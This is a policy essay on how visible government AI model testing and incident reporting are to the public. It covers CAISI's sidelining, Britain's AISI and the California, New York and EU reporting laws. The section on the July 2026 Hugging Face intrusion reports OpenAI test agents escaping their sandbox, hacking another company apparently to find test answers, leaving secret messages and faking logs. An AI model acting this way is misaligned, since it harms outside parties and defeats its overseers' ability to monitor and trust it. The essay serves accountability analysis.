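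Comparisons between countries understate what the Y2K repairs achieved. Sceptics reasonably pointed out that some countries, with Italy the usual example, had done much less to prepare and came through about as well. But those countries used much of the same software, which its makers had repaired for all their customers, and they may also have relied less on computers. It is still fair to ask whether some of the money was wasted.

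There was better evidence of the danger from the Y2K bug before 2000 arrived. Engineers set the clocks on test machines forward, saw which programs failed, corrected them and ran them again. The few faults they missed also showed that the danger was real. For example, a computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave some of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

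Little of this reached the public in a useful form. The US government published counts of how many critical systems were ready, which showed progress but not what would have happened without the work. Meanwhile, the press carried predictions of widespread breakdown. An uneventful night then looked like proof that the predictions were wrong, although successful repairs would have produced the same result.

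### Faults found before release

AI testing has the same problem with comparisons between countries. If AISI finds a fault and the developer fixes it for every customer, people in a country with no testing institute benefit as much as people in Britain. Someone who compared the two countries ten years later might find no difference in losses and conclude that the British institute had achieved nothing.

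However, testing AI safeguards can provide direct evidence of their effect, which is usually unavailable for a flood defence. When testers find a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, they can record how often it works, ask the developer for a fix, and try it again. If the attack succeeded 40 times out of 50 before the fix and twice out of 50 afterwards, the change would be clear without thousands of years of records. This kind of evidence is more like the engineers' trials with the clocks set forward than a count of years without a disaster.

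Faults are also more common than disasters, so researchers could learn from them sooner. If, again with invented figures, 30 per cent of models would have a serious fault at release without outside testing and 20 per cent with it, the same formula gives about 290 models in each group instead of 3,800 years. That's still a lot of models, but researchers could plausibly collect the data within a few years if they included smaller systems as well as the most advanced ones.

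This would show that testing removes faults, but not that it prevents losses. Perhaps no criminal would have discovered the fault, or the developer's own staff would have found it a week later. An institute could partly address the doubt about staff by recording whether the developer had already finished its own tests. To address the doubt about criminals, researchers would need to track similar faults that developers left unfixed in released models and see how often anyone exploited them.

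Gailmard and Patty's argument suggests that some people will distrust the institute's account of its own findings, because an institute that wants a bigger budget has reason to make faults sound serious, much as the leader could profit from overstating the cost of the levee. A company that calls for strict testing may be worried about its models, or may hope that the rules will be harder on smaller rivals, and voters can't easily tell which. An outside body with no stake in the institute's budget or the developers' sales could check a sample of the reported faults, including how much harm they could have caused.

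Such a check would help only if people trusted the body that did it. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests that disaster prevention suffers because it has no generally recognised experts. Mendelberg replied that such experts do exist and gave the federal emergency agency as the best-known example. Voters who can't judge a test result themselves may still trust an organisation they know, but few AI testers are familiar to the public.

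Even with good evidence, a government would probably get more credit for helping the victims of an AI attack than for preventing one. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that payments to people who lost money would win votes, while the tests might win none. The same incentive could favour the wrong kind of prevention. Healy and Malhotra suggest that highly visible spending on airport security after the September 2001 attacks may have been excessive. If ministers learn that only visible safeguards bring credit, they may pay for a prominent safety label on chatbots and neglect the hacking tests that nobody outside the institute will see.

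## What happened to government testing of AI models, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in early November 2023, during an international AI summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. Three years later, Britain's AISI was regularly publishing test results for leading American models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was still testing models but had stopped publishing its assessments. Mettler's theory suggests that CAISI was easy to weaken because few people knew what it did. The White House weakened it in several steps, and most of them left some record of what the public could see and who objected.

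### The order went and the institute stayed

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Few if any models of the time had needed that many operations. The order was public, but officials did not publish the test results.

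That autumn the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Members of Congress from both parties wanted it to be open from the start. According to Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director in December 2023 because they feared that the institute's planned funding for outside researchers might pay for work that companies would keep secret. One of the signatories, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the bill to write the institute into law.

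In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. At the end of that year, the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of a new model from each company. The evaluations reported how often each model completed hacking tasks and how it compared with older models, but few people outside the field probably read them.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, along with dozens of others, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the compulsory reports. The decision was highly public, since the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. Democrats criticised the decision but could not stop it, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress.

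The institute survived, though in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". It kept working with developers under voluntary agreements. Its survival fits the argument for obscurity better than it fits Mettler's, because Republicans had campaigned against the well-known order but left the little-known institute in place. But the order also placed duties on companies, which the institute did not, so the companies' dislike of those duties could explain the difference, rather than public opinion.

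### What CAISI lost between April and June 2026

CAISI's best-known publications under its new name were its evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released in September 2025 and May 2026. The first described serious security weaknesses. A company choosing a model could use these reports without knowing anything about AI policy.

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to the Associated Press.

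On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the department removed the announcement from its website without explanation. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished a new executive order (the story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Removing the announcement did not in itself cancel the agreements, and CAISI may have gone on testing the three companies' models, but visitors to the page could no longer find out that the agreements existed.

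Trump signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create the classified scheme for measuring models' hacking abilities, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the main say, and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, developers would find out whether a model was a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government early access. Selected "trusted partners" would then get the model before the general public. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, pointed out.

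About a week later, the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Cairncross wanted testing to give more weight to security. Some of his colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. The White House published a national security memo in the same week as the order. Its passage on AI threats named security officials but not CAISI.

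The dispute was therefore over who should run the tests and who should see the results. None of the officials involved seems to have wanted the government to stop testing models, although David Sacks, then one of the president's advisers on AI, warned that an overzealous process could slow companies down. The reported objections came from anonymous officials and from OpenAI, which had discussed CAISI's importance with the administration.

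### The intervention that users noticed

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit over the new framework, the company had 90 minutes to comply, so it suspended both models worldwide. The bureau used an export control power that no one had ever applied to AI model access. It later let a limited group of unnamed, government-approved partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

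People who used these models noticed the loss within hours and learned from news coverage that the government had caused it. The directive therefore met Arnold's conditions better than any government test of an AI model has. But people could see only that a product had disappeared, not the danger the government thought it was preventing. A published assessment might have shown them that danger. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision, which came out of a struggle among people the president listens to.

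If the government repeats this pattern, the public may come to know AI safeguards mainly as sudden interruptions. A drug regulator would have the same problem if it withdrew medicines without giving a reason, even if its testing was good.

### A framework that officials showed only to companies

In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government and industry share information about software weaknesses, including those that AI discovers. A press release said that it was already taking in reports, but did not name any participating company. The scheme appears to depend on a law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share such information. Congress had extended that law only until 30 September, and a senior official said that without another extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". So members of Congress had to decide whether to support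 a programme without knowing which companies were in it or on what terms.

The administration finished the framework for reviewing models at the start of August. An unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials presented the framework on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which accepted it.

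Journalists learned some of the framework's contents. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, whose weights anyone can download. They said it does not clearly define "state of the art". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether any foreign government would qualify. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms not in the meetings complained that they could not sensibly volunteer for a scheme whose terms they had not seen. Officials also told the companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

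The exclusion of open models weakens the case for halting all of CAISI's reports. There are good reasons to keep some test results from attackers, but DeepSeek's Chinese models are open, so anyone who wanted to attack them already had access, and the framework doesn't apply to them. CAISI could have continued its reports on Chinese models without revealing anything about the new reviews of American ones.

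Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It said it wanted only the text, the terms, the names of participants and the legal basis, not classified material. It argued that officials apply the framework afresh to each new model, so a document released after a year of litigation would describe decisions that nobody could still influence. The group also contrasted the government's silence with OpenAI's publication of a long report on one of its own failures within about six weeks.

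The government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". They withheld the records even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

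Officials gave odd reasons for withholding the seven pages. They cited Exemption 1 of the act, which covers properly classified information, although the White House had treated the framework as unclassified in August. A few passages may be classified, but officials also said that they could not release any part of any record separately. They cited Exemption 3, for information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5, which mainly protects internal deliberations and legal advice. A court may question whether the document is internal, because its contents were discussed at a meeting with the companies it covers.

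In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. CAISI formally remained part of the Commerce Department. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both groups have little evidence, because an informal arrangement leaves few documents to examine.

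Cairncross, who had halted CAISI's reports and put the June order into effect, lost his job that month. The Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Journal story, attributes his departure to a view that he lacked the credentials for the post. At the time, banks, airlines and federal agencies were suffering outages caused by patches for software flaws that AI had found. Officials were held responsible for outages that travellers and bank customers noticed, but there is no sign that the missing reports counted against him.

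### CAISI is sidelined but still working

In July Transformer judged that CAISI was "sidelined" but not under threat, and events since then mostly support this. CAISI has kept its budget and continued to test models. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. Since CAISI took the name CAISSI, Scale AI has published the first results from the chemistry test that the two built together.

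CAISI no longer has a permanent director or publishes its own assessments, and it has apparently lost much of its independence from the White House. It also had only a minor part in the two biggest decisions of the summer, the controls on Anthropic's models and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration weakened public reporting and civilian control, but the government as a whole may be testing models more thoroughly than before, since the NSA has more money and expertise than CAISI ever had. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are secret.

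### Who defended it

Several defenders appeared, some of them prominent. The table lists the main ones.

| Defender | What they did in 2026 | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spoke to officials and published a policy blueprint in June | More resources and responsibilities for CAISI |
| House Science Committee | Voted unanimously for a bill in June | A permanent place for CAISI in law |
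| Ted Budd, Republican senator | Wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser in June | Permission for CAISI to publish where possible |
| Five Democratic senators | Wrote to senior officials in August | An unclassified account of the policy, and eventually a law |
| Protect Democracy | Filed a records request in August and a lawsuit in September | The framework's text, terms, participants and legal basis |
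| Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 26 other groups | Wrote to the president in September | Publication of the framework |

Few of them defended testing as a way to keep people safe. Budd (2026) praised CAISI's reports on DeepSeek because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and because open findings help American researchers. He also welcomed the NSA's role. According to MeriTalk's summary of their letter, the five Democrats argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. These arguments about competition probably had a better chance with the Trump administration than a warning about catastrophe. But a senator who values CAISI for its reports on Chinese models might not fight for a critical report on an American one.

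The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories was mostly about democratic accountability. They accepted that the government might need to keep parts of the framework secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Adam Thierer of R Street had told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". He wanted to see the framework in part because he suspected he would oppose it.

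Such a coalition can demand disclosure, since people who want stricter testing and people who want none both gain from reading the rules. It would probably break up once the White House published the framework. Protect Democracy comes closer to defending testing itself. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's account of its lawsuit, Allen (2026) wrote that developers' most advanced models should undergo rigorous tests. But his main concern was that this administration had used regulatory power to reward and punish companies, and might do it again with AI.

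Whether any mass group acted depends on whether signing a letter counts. Common Cause, Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity all have large numbers of members or supporters, and all signed, but signing takes an organisation little effort. The recorded opposition consists of letters, a lawsuit, a committee vote and private lobbying, none of which required ordinary members to do anything. No trade union signed the letter, nor did any bank, hospital or insurer, although these are the organisations with the most to lose from an attack. The people who gave sworn statements in support of Protect Democracy included Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, who both follow AI policy as part of their jobs.

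*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined data centres' local effects, such as electricity use, with the behaviour of AI models, so the result reveals little about views on testing, but it makes it harder to believe that nobody cared enough about AI to act. More likely, people who cared about AI had not heard that a small office in the Commerce Department had stopped publishing reports.

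CAISI's defenders had achieved little by early November. Budd asked for the reports on 26 June, and more than four months later the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing them. Protect Democracy had a list of documents it could not read. Anthropic had both of its models back on general sale 18 days after the June directive, and Transformer reported that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. The cases are not equal, since a worldwide suspension does far more immediate damage than a missing report. But Anthropic and its customers also knew exactly what they had lost and whom to call. Nobody lost anything so definite when CAISI's reports stopped, so its defenders had to rely on principle.

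### Bills to make testing permanent

The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision, and a later secretary could close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved on 25 June, would write it into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

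Obernolte, the sponsor, called $20 million insufficient. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew what CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a spending ceiling of $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the amount before the full House voted. No later progress is known.

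The bill would stop a president from abolishing CAISI by memo, but a president could still leave it without a director or keep it out of important decisions. To prevent another halt in publication, Congress would have to require CAISI to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details. The Pentagon's recent treatment of its own weapons-testing reports shows that even this might not be enough.

The Great American AI Act, a larger draft from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further by moving CAISI out of NIST and requiring developers of the most advanced models to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. This would give auditors a stake in the system, as Swedish unions had in the unemployment funds. But the draft also included preemption, meaning federal law would override state AI laws, and too few Democrats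 would accept that. By July the draft had almost no chance of passing in that Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release or after substantial changes, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that might help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, a developer could release the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

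This bill would give government testers the legal force that neither CAISI nor AISI has. But MeriTalk reports that an intelligence agency would conduct the reviews, and mentions no duty to publish anything. Compulsory tests could therefore be as invisible as voluntary ones, and developers would have a stronger reason to lobby against them. If the deadline clause worked as written, a government that disliked the law could also quietly defeat it by giving the NSA too few reviewers to finish in time.

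The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Gottheimer and Obernolte will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. A subpoena from one of them might make the framework public sooner than Protect Democracy's lawsuit would. It would also make testing a more partisan issue than it was in June, when every member of the Science Committee voted the same way.

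### Britain's institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023. Labour won the election of July 2024 and soon shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's AI and computing projects, but it kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and focused it more on crime and national security. The Trump administration made a similar change to the American institute four months later. The British institute kept publishing after its change.

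AISI's work is visible beyond its website and the newspapers. It has released its testing software, Inspect, for free, so evaluators around the world use it and would notice if AISI stopped maintaining it. Its findings also appear in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which credit no findings to CAISI. CAISI might still have made findings that it passed to officials or that the companies left out.

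AISI's budget is another difference, and published comparisons disagree about its size. The Associated Press makes it about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer almost six times. Both imply that AISI gets somewhere between $80 million and $90 million a year. They disagree about CAISI. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress allocates each year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, which makes $15 million. If AISI has $85 million, for example, the two ratios are:

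85 ÷ 10 = 8.5  
85 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.7

Transformer's figure is the better guide to what CAISI can do this year, while the Associated Press's is the better guide to what Congress has committed to. AISI would still have more than four times CAISI's budget if CAISI received the $20 million in Obernolte's bill, but CAISI would have the larger budget if it received the $100 million he wanted.

AISI is also well connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These connections may have protected it more than its publications did. There is no evidence that British voters would punish a government for closing AISI, or that Labour ministers feared they would. The ministers inherited an institute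 that had expert staff, the cooperation of developers and a good reputation among people who advised them.

### Why the comparison proves less than it seems to

Two institutes are a small sample, and they differ in much more than visibility. Most of the leading developers are American. A US agency that reports a weakness in an American model embarrasses a company with friends and enemies in the White House, and may reveal a weakness that American intelligence agencies would like to keep secret. A British agency faces less of this pressure at home. AISI also matters less to the companies, because its findings cannot keep a model off the American market.

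The dispute between Trump and Anthropic further complicates the American case. CAISI probably lost a director because of it, and the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks gave security officials a reason to take charge of testing, which they might have done however popular CAISI was. In Britain, the security agencies already worked with AISI, so a more dangerous model gave them less reason to take over its work.

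Political weakness may also cause invisibility, the reverse of what Mettler's theory suggests. CAISI published its evaluations until June 2026, but by then the White House had already removed CAISI's director and deleted its announcement. The loss of publicity was therefore a result of political weakness as well as a possible cause of more. Likewise, AISI may be able to publish because its position is secure. Evidence that a minister considered cutting AISI and drew back because people would notice would help to separate the two explanations, but nobody has reported such a case.

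The Pentagon's treatment of its office for testing new weapons is the best reason to be cautious about attributing CAISI's treatment to anything specific to AI. The office had published annual reports for years, as the law required. In August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had removed all of them from its public website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. The office had already lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget under an earlier order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

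The weapons testers had a longer public record than CAISI, a legal duty to publish, and members of Congress who publicly protested, including Senator Elizabeth Warren. They still lost more than CAISI did. Their case suggests that an administration determined to withhold test results can do so even when specialists know the testing office well. Most voters had probably never read a weapons-testing report either, so the case doesn't show what would happen to an office whose reports they used.

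## What incident reporting laws let the public see

New laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to report the most serious AI incidents to an authority, but the reporting rules do not require anyone to tell the public about a particular case. This gives the public less than the rules for the Pentagon's weapons testers, who had a legal duty to publish their reports, although officials still took those reports offline. People who want to know whether the AI laws are useful have to wait for yearly summaries or rely on companies, victims and journalists.

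### Who has to tell whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or has started such a training run. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Three require that harm has already happened: death or injury because an outsider got access to the model's weights, death or injury because the developer lost control of the model, or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

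The report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the law's 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked difference from California's 15 days. New York defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so its officials will learn about the same few events sooner.

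The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models and requires them to report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, which the law firm act legal lists in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the code, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed its main rules for those systems, so this duty will matter more in a few years than it does now.

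The table sets out the four duties. It draws on the reporting section of SB 53 (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the European Commission's *Article 73* and act legal's account of Article 55.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
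| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened, which tells the Commission |
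| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same terms | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the voluntary code) | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Open to a public-records request? | No | No | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
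| Summary | Yearly from 1 January 2027, anonymised and aggregated | Yearly from 1 January 2028, anonymised and aggregated, with any recommended changes to the law | The article requires none | The article requires none |

Legislators in both states exempted the reports from public-records law, so a journalist cannot request one as Protect Democracy requested the White House framework. California's exemption also covers whistleblower reports and companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. In Europe, the duty of confidentiality comes from Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, says confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

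California requires AI developers to tell the public more before an incident than after one. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role in them. Incident reports go to an office that does not have to release them.

### What the summaries will hold

California's summary goes to the governor and the Legislature. SB 53 does not require anyone to publish it, but the public will probably be able to read it, because its page in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link. New York's summary goes to the governor and eight named office-holders in the legislature.

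Neither summary may include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even without those exceptions, officials will find it hard to give useful detail without identifying the developers, because perhaps a dozen companies in the world train models this large. If the first Californian summary describes two incidents well, anyone who follows the industry will guess whose they were. To avoid this, cautious officials may write almost nothing.

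There is no official count of incidents yet. The register shows no reports filed and lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A count of zero would not settle her question, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had ignored the law, or that the definition of an incident is so narrow that it excludes serious events. There is already good evidence for the last explanation.

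### The victim spoke first

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Its agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

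The public learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected it, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. Its post, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, acknowledged that Hugging Face had disclosed the incident the week before. It's impossible to know whether OpenAI would have published anything if Hugging Face had stayed quiet, though the day before its post the company had volunteered an account of a different model that escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

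SB 53 played no part. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed this partly to an exclusion for the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

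That changed on 26 August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The deception clause now looks much easier to satisfy than it did when Snow testified. The remaining obstacle is the requirement that the incident show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. A developer has to settle that question before deciding whether to file, although the purpose of a report is to help officials settle it.

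METR's report was a voluntary disclosure, and OpenAI set its limits. METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

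The largest disclosure came from a court filing. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents publicly but had told investigators about more than 80. If that is right, the public had heard of at most about a third of them. Not all of these were necessarily successful attacks, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. No court has yet tested the complaint's claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major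 laboratory had found.

The complaint also mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. The reporting section of SB 53 doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its agents have entered. If one of these incidents qualified for reporting, the report would go to California officials. Australian officials would have to notice the intrusion themselves or rely on the company to tell them.

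### Failures make news and reports do not

Newspaper readers who followed this story learned that AI agents had escaped, that a company had suffered for it, and that California's law had not applied. Most were probably hearing of SB 53 for the first time. If the law had worked, OpenAI would have filed a few lines with the Office of Emergency Services, officials might have warned other developers, and those developers might have tightened their own tests. Hardly anyone would have known. Because the public sees these failures but not the office that is supposed to learn from them, each new incident can make the reporting system look useless even while it is improving.

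Bonta's lawsuit is much easier for a voter to follow. It has a named politician, a named company and a demand for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, and it is probably the closest any government has come to traceable action on AI incidents. It also shows how credit can be misplaced, since a prosecutor who sues after a disaster gets publicity, much as presidents in Healy and Malhotra's study won votes for relief but not for preparedness.

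California lets members of the public submit incident reports through the same confidential portal as developers, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the law from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. But the office must review only the developers' reports. It "may" review the others, and the law does not entitle anyone to a reply. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes nearly everything an ordinary user would want to report. If a chatbot gave a mother's son dangerous advice, that would not qualify unless, for instance, the developer lost control of the model and her son was hurt.

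Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish rules that make AI visible to the state from rules that give an affected person something to use, such as a right to notice or a way to challenge a decision. Their main evidence is from North Carolina, where the state must already keep track of the AI systems it uses but residents cannot yet enforce a right to notice. They also describe a federal example. Since December 2020, US agencies have had to list the AI systems they use. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out. Its April 2025 replacement kept the list but dropped those two duties.

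That sequence counts against the view that visibility protects a safeguard, because the part that was lost was the one people could have noticed. But the duties had lasted only about a year, so few people can have come to rely on them. The child tax credit was also too brief for its users to organise around.

### What pilots tell NASA

The usual argument for keeping reports confidential is that people report more, and more honestly, when nobody can use the report against them. Most of the evidence for this comes from aviation.

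In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misreading the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised leniency. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports.

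The scheme still works in much the same way. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. It is hard to say how much of that number confidentiality explains, because nobody ran a controlled experiment and flying has grown enormously since the 1970s. But pilots would probably send in far fewer reports under their own names.

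This evidence supports less secrecy than California and New York have adopted. NASA protects the identity of people who report incidents but puts their reports in a public database, where anyone can read a pilot's own description of what went wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, also treats anonymity for those who report and what happens after a report as separate choices. California and New York let officials withhold the account of the incident as well as the name of the person who reported it.

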